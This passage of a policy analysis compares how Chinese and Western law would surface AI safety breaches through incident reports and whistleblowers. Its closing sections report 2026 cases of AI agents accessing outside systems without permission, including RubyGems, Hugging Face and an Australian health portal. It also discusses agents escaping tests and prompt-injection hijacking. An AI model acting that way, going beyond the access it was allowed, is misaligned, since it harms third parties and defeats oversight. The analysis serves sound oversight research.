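Nobody knows the value of *p* at AI companies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated *p* for three secrets that insiders eventually exposed. He wanted to test whether thousands of scientists could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, then worked backwards to find the lowest *p* consistent with that.

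| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | Lowest yearly *p* | Yearly chance of a leak from 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied treatment to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% | 5% |

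The last column applies the simple formula to Grimes's estimates. Even his highest estimate is about 40 times lower than 1%. But he deliberately counted far more people than could have known, such as the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and this lowers *p*. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal. If they alone had known, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 0.4%. That is probably too high, since the scandal went beyond hair analysis, but it shows that *p* depends strongly on who is counted as having known.

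Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more soon fail, but at his lowest estimated leak rate, *p*, about 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years with only a 5% chance of exposure. He acknowledges that secrets that never came out may have had even lower leak rates than the exposed ones he studied, though he thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for this. His model, which he used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, also assumes that leaks are independent.

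The FBI case shows another gap between the formula and enforcement. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the scandal, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. By the formula's standard, the secret failed in the first year, but the public did not learn of it until 1998.

### Two secret weapons programmes

Some governments have kept dangerous projects secret for much longer. Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985 and secretly photographed its underground plutonium plant. The Sunday Times published his evidence in October 1986. Experts who examined it estimated that Israel could have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

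American officials had suspected an Israeli bomb since the 1960s, but US inspectors who visited Dimona in that decade did not find the plutonium plant. Vanunu provided proof of the program and a sense of its scale, almost 20 years after historians usually say Israel built its first weapons. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him before the article appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept its weapons. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a violation of any rule that others could enforce.

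The Soviet Union broke the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. After joining, it expanded its own programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they got their first detailed account from a senior insider only in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France.

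Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In 1991 their experts visited several sites, where Soviet officials continued to deny everything. One of those officials, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and described an even larger programme than Pasechnik had described. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

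Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme. If even 10,000 of them had known its purpose and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year, the West would have received about 100 reports a year. Many knew only what their own laboratory did, and all of them risked severe punishment. Alibek has said he believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own. A belief like that can keep a whole workforce quiet, and AI researchers who think every competitor is cutting the same corners might stay silent for a similar reason.

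### Whistleblowers in plans to verify AI agreements

Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty expect insiders to help, but none of the main proposals relies on them alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares the search for secret AI projects with past efforts to find covert weapons programmes. It concludes that AI research appears harder to detect, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. It recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret projects, along with interviews and other intelligence work. It also suggests sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project, which could make scientists wary of joining a real one.

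*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that governments could have them ready in less than a year. It proposes asylum for people who report violations, and reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Vanunu's abduction shows why asylum would need to include physical protection. The rating covers only how easily governments could create a programme, not how soon anyone would use it. The Soviet case suggests that a treaty's members could wait much longer than a year for someone to report a violation.

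*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state might block or alter a whistleblower's report as well as punish the sender. It adds that people need enough information to recognise a violation before they can report it, and a state could keep them from having it by telling each team as little as possible. Inspectors could partly counter this by interviewing people from many teams and comparing their answers.

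*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a more hopeful account of motives, arguing that people who work on a forbidden project may come forward because they fear superintelligence. It also considers paying them, but notes that other countries may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. Such payments would be easier to defend if an international body offered them on the same terms to whistleblowers from every member country than if one government paid another's scientists.

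## China's reporting channels

An AI treaty would need insiders to come forward in China as well as in the West, but Chinese law does little to help them. The law relies mainly on companies, which must report certain events to the state within hours. No Chinese statute appears to specifically protect employees who report that an AI model is dangerous.

### What companies owe the state

The broadest reporting duty comes from the national measures on cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in September 2025. They took effect on 1 November and apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including any AI developer with an online product. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information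 systems or data and adversely affects the country, society and the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human mistake, a software fault or a natural disaster.

The measures sort incidents into four levels of severity. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), companies must report only the top three. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) is less sure, because the measures do not expressly exempt the lowest level. Morgan Lewis is probably right, since the article that creates the duty names only the upper three. An incident can reach a level in several ways, including these:

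| | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | 100 million or more |
| People who lose transport or utilities | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
| Failure of critical infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |

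An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident to its regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours. Everyone else, presumably including most AI developers, has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which then has an hour to inform the national one. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The first Chinese report can be short, covering what happened, the damage and the company's response. In CBL Translations' version, the remaining details are due within 24 hours, but the official online form, as AnJie Broad translates it, allows 72. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution.

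If a late or false report leads to serious harm, the company and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties. They may escape punishment if they took proper precautions and reported on time. A security manager therefore has a personal reason to send the report even when her superiors would rather wait. Outside maintenance firms have a weaker role, because the measures only require their contracts to make them notify the company.

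A separate duty covers software flaws before anyone exploits them. Rules that took effect on 1 September 2021 require makers of network products to report security vulnerabilities promptly (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). They have two days to notify a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) identifies the ministry as a main supervisor of the system. Companies must also keep a channel open for outsiders' reports and store its records for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

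The ministry takes this channel seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules encourage people to warn a product's maker, but Alibaba did not also promptly tell the ministry, which suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Other engineers could reasonably conclude that they should tell the state first.

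China's AI-specific rules mostly concern content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The article sets no deadline in hours. Article 15 requires a complaints channel for the public, and Article 18 gives users the right to report a service that breaks the rules.

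Providers must also register their algorithms with the CAC and carry out a security assessment if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Through registration, the state learns who runs an algorithm, what type it is and what it does. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, treat registration and assessment as the core requirements for such products. They also report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services in July 2023 because the apps lacked a required licence. Companies that want to sell to the Chinese public therefore have a strong reason to deal with the regulator before launch.

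### Which duties would reveal a dangerous model

| Duty | Dangerous capability found in an internal test | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident report | No | If it causes enough damage to networks or data |
| Vulnerability report | No | Only a software flaw that made it possible, and only if the flaw is in a product |
| Report of illegal content or use | No, though it covers a user who exploits the capability for a crime | Only if the model produces illegal content |
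| Registration and security assessment | Only if the assessment tests for it | Unlikely, since both concern public services |

A developer whose tests show that its model can help someone make a nerve agent has no cybersecurity incident to report, because the ability alone has not harmed a network. Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore not apply in the earlier example, where a company gives 400 engineers a model that never had its weapons test. They also contain no requirement to run that test.

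Loss of control is more likely to trigger a report, but the report may come from the victim rather than the developer. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a hacking test in Hangzhou and wipe another firm's servers, causing 6 million yuan of damage. The victim has to report the incident within four hours of learning about it, but may not know where the attack came from. The developer knows, but its own network is intact, and the measures do not clearly require it to report harm to another firm's network. The developer would have to tell the police if it suspected a crime. If the agents escaped and did no damage, neither firm would have an incident to report, although the escape would be a valuable warning.

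The security assessment could in principle fill part of this gap. But *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the draft national standard for generative AI as aimed mainly at content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its rule. The government issued the final standard in April 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) expresses doubt about how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

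In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide to handling incidents at generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that it covers ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. The guide addresses AI dangers more directly than the general measures do. One of its examples is a model that shares hacking techniques, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The guide's most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. But LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) describes it as a practical guide to grading and managing incidents, and guides of this kind are not legally binding.

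### The rules of 2026

China does not appear to have adopted a rule in 2026 requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities or a loss of control. The legislature's standing committee passed an amended Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a Japanese guide for companies. The law's new article on AI provides for state support for research and stronger monitoring of risks, but it does not specify what companies must report.

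Existing channels have begun to deal with AI agents. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions of OpenClaw, a popular agent, carried high security risks. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of hidden instructions that could hijack OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China. So the vulnerability system can cover flaws in an agent, but a model that pursues a harmful goal without any software flaw would still be hard to fit into it.

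The CAC and other agencies have also issued a policy paper on AI agents, and the government's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A report on agent standards proposes eight new ones, including standards for security testing and for how agents work together. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in July the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, was still promising to speed up a general AI law.

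The state does recognise catastrophic risk. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from its incident guide, covers weapons misuse and loss of control and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). AI Safety in China reports that in September 2026 the country's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI's role in biological risks, and that TC260 released a third version of its framework. But it also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. If many officials share that view, a reporting duty may be delayed.

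### What an employee can do herself

The incident measures encourage individuals to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and the CAC takes these reports through a hotline (12387), a website and an email address. The website's form seems to require the reporter's name and mobile number. Other hotlines take complaints about local government (12345), market regulation (12315) and illegal online content (12377). An engineer could call any of them about an AI danger, but the person answering might not know which office should handle it.

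An engineer who uses her company's public chatbot could also complain under Article 18 of China's generative AI measures, which gives "users" the right to complain. But the measures do not mention employees or forbid employers from punishing people who complain.

China's government has endorsed rewards for insiders in principle. In 2019 the State Council, the national cabinet, told regulators to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants and to reward and strictly protect people who expose serious violations or major hidden dangers. Two fields have gone furthest:

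- **Market regulation.** Under measures in force since December 2021, people who report serious violations, for example of food, drug or product safety rules, can receive 1%, 3% or 5% of the resulting fine, depending on how good their evidence is. The maximum is 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, and regulators can pay insiders more than other reporters within the scheme.
- **Workplace safety.** Under rules from 2018, someone who reports a major hazard or violation can receive 15% of the fine, up to 300,000 yuan. Since 2020 the emergency management ministry has told local authorities to pay a company's own workers a higher rate.

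The market-regulation percentages are lower than the SEC's 10% to 30%, while the 15% for workplace safety falls within that range. The caps in both schemes matter more at an AI company, where an engineer who loses her job could forgo far more than 1 million yuan. She may also receive no reward. Workplace safety law mainly concerns accidents in production, so it fits a report of a gas leak better than a report that a language model could help terrorists. A market regulator could pay her if her report exposed a major violation, but no Chinese rule seems to make an untested model a violation in itself.

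Protection against retaliation is similarly uneven. The constitution forbids anyone to retaliate against citizens who report wrongdoing by officials. Officials can be imprisoned under the Criminal Law for abusing their powers to punish an accuser, but that offence does not cover private managers. Article 54 of the Work Safety Law does bar employers from cutting a worker's pay or ending her contract because she criticised or reported the company's safety problems. An AI engineer could try to use this article, but she would have to persuade a court that a dangerous model is a workplace safety problem.

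Under ordinary labour law, a Chinese employer generally needs a legal reason to dismiss someone, which most American employers do not. If it has none, the dismissed employee can ask for her job back or take compensation of two months' wages for each year of service. The law counts wages only up to three times the local average, so the compensation is modest for well-paid staff. If the local average were 12,000 yuan a month, the cap would be 36,000. An engineer who earned 100,000 a month and stayed for three years would then receive 2 × 3 × 36,000, or 216,000 yuan, which is just over two months of her actual pay.

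### What discourages reports

A Chinese engineer who reports could lose her job and also be prosecuted. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as in defence and diplomacy. Officials decide what is secret, and she might not know that they regard a particular model or data centre as sensitive. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to life imprisonment in serious cases. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that are not formally secret if they relate to national security and interests.

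Such rules are increasingly likely to cover AI work. In spring 2026 Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and China Policy took this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's parent held their passports. Even a private conversation with a foreign evaluator could be dangerous for an engineer in that position.

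She could also be accused of spreading rumours, for which police can detain people for up to ten days. Under the Criminal Law, someone who invents a danger, epidemic or disaster and spreads the story online can go to prison for up to three years, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. Prosecutors would have to show that she knew the information was false, but the police can question her long before a court considers that. Police use these powers regularly. In June 2026 police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of people using AI to make and spread rumours, according to Merits & Tree. These laws make a public warning much riskier, particularly when some of the facts are uncertain, but they don't make a confidential report to a regulator illegal.

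### Wuhan, December 2019

China has already tested a system for getting bad news to Beijing quickly. In 2003 officials hid cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The government then built an online network that let hospitals report dangerous infections straight to the national disease control centre, so that district, city and provincial offices could no longer hold up a report.

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. According to a New York Times investigation published in March 2020, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national reporting network. National health officials first learned of the outbreak when somebody leaked two internal Wuhan documents online on 30 December.

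On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat that seven people had SARS. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later they made Li sign a statement that his message was untrue. The disease was COVID-19, which is caused by a close relative of the SARS virus, so Li had misidentified it but was right that it was dangerous. An AI engineer's first warning could easily misidentify a real danger in the same way.

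National officials also held back information. The Associated Press found that the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The public did not hear that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, when the state had known about the disease for three weeks. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said on state television that he had needed authorisation to release information.

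Researchers at the University of Southampton used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken its control measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. But an earlier report might not have led to earlier action. Li died of the disease on 7 February. In March, national investigators found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew his reprimand and apologised.

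China's revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, rewards early reports and excuses people whose reports turn out to be mistaken. No similar rule exists for AI, although the problem of uncertain early evidence is much the same.

The weakness that undermined the disease network may also affect the cybersecurity measures, because most developers' reports go first to a provincial office. Local governments want their AI companies to succeed. In July 2026 alone, Wuhan published draft measures to support AI agents and Hangzhou consulted on a regulation to promote its AI industry, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. An official who reports a disaster at a leading local company may damage the policy his superiors are promoting. Officials can be punished under the measures for failing to pass on reports, but the legal ban on concealing epidemics did not protect the disease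 network in 2019.

In one respect, an AI breach is easier to hide than a disease outbreak. Patients in the outbreak arrived at several hospitals, each with staff who could see that something was wrong. A loss of control inside one company might have a dozen witnesses, all working for the same employer.

### The anonymous account from Huawei

The best-known recent disclosure from inside a Chinese AI developer was made outside official channels. In July 2025, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted an account on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The author alleged that colleagues had taken models by Alibaba and DeepSeek, trained them further and presented them as Huawei's own work.

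A few days earlier, another anonymous group had published a statistical comparison suggesting that the new Pangu Pro model came from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building the model by further training someone else's, but said it had used some open-source code and followed the licence terms. The denial came before the insider's account, so it did not cover the wider claims made there. Nobody has publicly verified the author's identity, and no Chinese authority is known to have investigated.

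Although the dispute was about copying and credit rather than safety, it shows that a Chinese AI employee can get a detailed accusation to a worldwide audience, at least for a while and on a subject that does not threaten the state. Huawei's release of the model's weights probably also helped the author, because outsiders could examine them for signs of copying. Outsiders could not tell from weights whether a company had skipped a safety test. An anonymous author making that accusation would have to publish internal records, which would increase the risk of being identified or prosecuted.

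### What Chinese AI companies publish

Several large Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, publish ways to report corruption and other misconduct. None of the leading Chinese developers appears to have published a whistleblowing policy that covers AI safety.

The Hong Kong stock exchange may do more than mainland AI rules to change this. Under its governance code, listed companies should let employees raise concerns confidentially and anonymously with a committee of mostly independent directors, or explain why they don't. Z.ai listed on the exchange in January 2026 and raised a further HK$31.4 billion there that summer, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. The code covers "possible improprieties" of any kind, so an engineer could use the channel to report that managers had hidden a failed safety test. But the code does not give her a right to sue, and directors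 who answer to shareholders may not want to pass her report to a regulator.

Chinese safety frameworks give insiders little practical help. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments on AI safety. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but do not appear to have promised to protect employees who report failures. The first version of TC260's governance framework recommended a complaints system for the public, but not one for staff. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework, which sets red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. It is also voluntary, so even if a developer adopted it in full, its employees would gain no new legal protection.

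Outside testing can provide some of the information that insiders might otherwise reveal. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. When Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July 2026, its risk measures had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Anyone can act on such results without relying on an employee who may be afraid to report, but the results provide little information about models that a company keeps to itself.

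### The case for reporting to the state

Speed is the clearest advantage of the Chinese design. A developer that follows the incident measures tells the state within four hours, when an American engineer who wants to report might still be looking for a lawyer. If an escaped agent is spreading from one data centre to another, those hours could decide whether anyone can stop it. The advantage disappears if the company spends a week deciding that the event was not an incident, because the four hours start only once the company knows about the incident, and the company makes the first judgement of how serious it is.

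The system also depends less on an employee's courage, and a manager who conceals a serious incident may be penalized herself. AnJie Broad notes that fines under the personal information law could reach 5% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, that would be 500 million yuan (about $70 million), compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. But this maximum applies to grave breaches involving personal information, so a developer that hid an escaped agent without losing anyone's data would probably face a much smaller fine.

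The state can also act on what it learns. Under Article 19 of the generative AI measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. It is unclear whether California's Attorney General can do anything about a danger that breaks no law. A Chinese regulator that took such a danger seriously would have many more ways to put pressure on the company. But so far, Chinese regulators' public campaigns have mostly concerned content.

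### Filtered reports and the lack of another outlet

The main objection is that leaders in Beijing can't use their power to act on a warning that never reaches them. If a warning has to pass through five people or offices, and each passes on bad news 80% of the time, it reaches Beijing only about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

Air pollution data provide better evidence than this simple model. Chinese cities used to collect their own pollution readings, and officials had reason to understate them. When the central government installed automatic monitors that sent data directly to Beijing, reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35%, according to a study by the economist Michael Greenstone and three colleagues. They compared readings just before and just after each city's switch, so a sudden rise in real pollution is unlikely to explain the increase. Local officials had probably been hiding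 much of the pollution for years.

An insider in China also has few other places to report if the first office ignores her. She can petition a higher authority, but it will often send the complaint back to the local government concerned. Newspapers operate under Party supervision, and no opposition legislator can hold a hearing. In the United States, by contrast, California's Attorney General might take up a report that the federal government ignored, or the reverse. If the Chinese leadership ordered a developer to cross a safety limit, for example in a military project, the employee would be reporting the breach to the people who ordered it.

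The state may also want the information for other purposes. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that China's industry ministry shared software vulnerabilities with bodies linked to the country's intelligence service. An engineer who reports a way to make a model produce cyberweapons might wonder whether officials will have the flaw fixed or exploit it.

Central officials have good reasons to want honest reports, since a loss of control over AI would threaten them too. With the pollution monitors, they got better information by bypassing local officials. They could similarly require data centres to send records of large training runs and security alerts directly to Beijing. This would be harder than measuring dust in the air, because a developer's own engineers control the systems that create those records. If the engineers switched off an alert or never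 ran a test, there might be no record to send, and Beijing would again need someone inside the company to report it.

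## Which breaches each system can detect

Protected employees in the West can report anything they can connect to a broken law or, in some places, a serious danger, while Chinese developers have to report only the kinds of events that the rules list. Some breaches are therefore much easier to discover under one system than the other, and a few would probably go undetected under both.

### Six breaches compared

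The Western column describes a large developer in California unless it names another authority. An asterisk marks an inference, where neither the text of a law nor a documented case settles the matter.

| Breach | Who would know | Would they recognise it? | West: where a report goes and who could act | China: where a report goes and who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promised test skipped | The testing team and the managers who skipped it* | Yes, if the promise names the test* | The Attorney General, who can seek a fine | No duty to report; regulators could press the company if they found out* |
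| A false public safety statement | Staff who know the facts behind it* | Usually, unless the statement is vague* | The Attorney General, who can seek a fine; the SEC, if it misled investors | No duty to report; a market regulator might treat it as false advertising* |
| A dangerous capability found and concealed | The testers and the managers they told* | They would see the danger, but perhaps not a breach* | The Attorney General or a federal authority; it is unclear who could act if the company broke no law | No duty to report; regulators could press the company if they found out* |
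| An AI agent reaching outside systems without permission | The victim, and sometimes the developer's security staff | Often not at first | Any law enforcement agency; several state attorneys general have acted | The victim tells the cyberspace authorities if the damage is serious enough; they and the police could act |
| A secret training run | Engineers and data-centre staff* | Only if they know that someone has forbidden it or should have declared it* | The Attorney General, but few laws limit training | No duty to report it unless it leads to a public service* |
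| A project run by the state | Cleared staff and officials* | They may believe that it is lawful* | Inspectors general and Congress, which can investigate or cut funding | The authorities that ordered it* |

Protected employees are most useful when a company skips a test it promised to run, because its testers know it was skipped and can report this as a violation of SB 53. No Chinese rule appears to require such a test, so a company in China has no test results to submit and its employees have no obvious violation to report.

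Even in California, the report may come late. Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India was more than a year old when Daniel Kokotajlo revealed it. In Beri and Baker's sample, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and in cases with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A developer could skip a three-week test and release the model long before a typical whistleblower came forward.

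A false statement is harder to hide because the company has to publish it. Suppose a developer announces that it monitors all its AI agents around the clock. An engineer who knows the monitoring was off for a week can see that this is untrue, even if she doesn't work on safety. She would have much less to report if the company had said only that it took monitoring seriously. Chinese law forbids false advertising, so a Chinese engineer could report the claim to a market regulator, but a claim in a technical report may not count as an advertisement.

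If managers hide a test result that reveals a dangerous capability, the testers are probably covered employees who can tell California's Attorney General. However, he may have no power to intervene. Chinese officials could probably make a developer withdraw the model, but no rule clearly obliges the company to tell them about the result.

When an agent reaches systems outside the company, the victim is a possible outside witness. In the United States, many authorities can then act. After the attack on Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and California sued in November.

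Both systems would struggle to detect a secret training run, mainly because developers have few duties to declare one. SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a model, not when it trains one, and China's registration rules apply to public services. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a computing threshold, but it is unclear whether this covers a model that never reaches the European market. A treaty could forbid certain runs, but data-centre staff would see only heavy chip and electricity use, which looks much the same whether or not a run is legal.

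Only a few people may know about an internal system, as with OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face attack. The company wrote, in a passage CyberScoop quotes, that the model was for internal research and "only used by a small number of OpenAI personnel". Nothing suggests that training the model was illegal, but outsiders appear to have learned about it only because its agents attacked another company.

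State-run projects are hard to detect for different reasons. Staff may know exactly what they are building but believe that it is lawful, or that a rival is doing the same, so they may not report it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" through an inspector general to Congress, whose members do not answer to the president. A Chinese employee would have to complain to the state that ordered the project. Insiders do sometimes expose state projects. Intelligence was the most common industry in Beri and Baker's sample, with 20% of the cases, although lists of famous whistleblowers probably exaggerate its share.

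### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents accessed external systems without permission. The incidents below all happened at American companies, so they directly test only the Western half of the comparison.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
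| Google's model entered three companies' systems | Probably May | Google | Up to about four months |
| OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a library of free software | May | Outside researchers | Four months |
| OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face | May | OpenAI in part, then an outside researcher | Over three months for part, over four for the rest |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | June | Australia's prime minister | About three months |
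| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later | Three days |
| Meta's model attacked outside systems | Unclear | Meta | Unclear |
| Anthropic's model entered outside systems in a fourth incident | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear |

The July attack became public fastest because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

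RubyGems also noticed quickly, and suspended new registrations the day after the main flood of malicious packages began. But security companies could not work out what the packages were for. On 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents, based on public traces that included hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

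Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face in May, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI had disclosed part of that activity in August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's own employees realised its agents were responsible only after outsiders found out. If they were right, no whistleblower law could have brought the truth out sooner.

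In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and e-mailed the agency responsible on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after the agent entered the portal. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the government, which took another 14 days to tell the public. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

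A four-hour reporting deadline like China's could have eliminated most of the delay of 29 days or more after OpenAI learned of the breach, if the breach had been serious enough to trigger it. It would not have shortened the earlier weeks, when OpenAI did not know about the breach. Western countries may now adopt a similar duty. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

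Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their own incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three outside organisations. The breaches happened during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta made its disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios.

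Google's timing is less certain. Lau and colleagues include it among the companies that disclosed incidents in September, while bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian-language news item, dates an incident involving Google's Gemini model to May. Relying on that date alone would be risky. The New York Times reported that the incidents at all three companies happened without the companies' knowledge, so their employees probably had nothing to report at the time.

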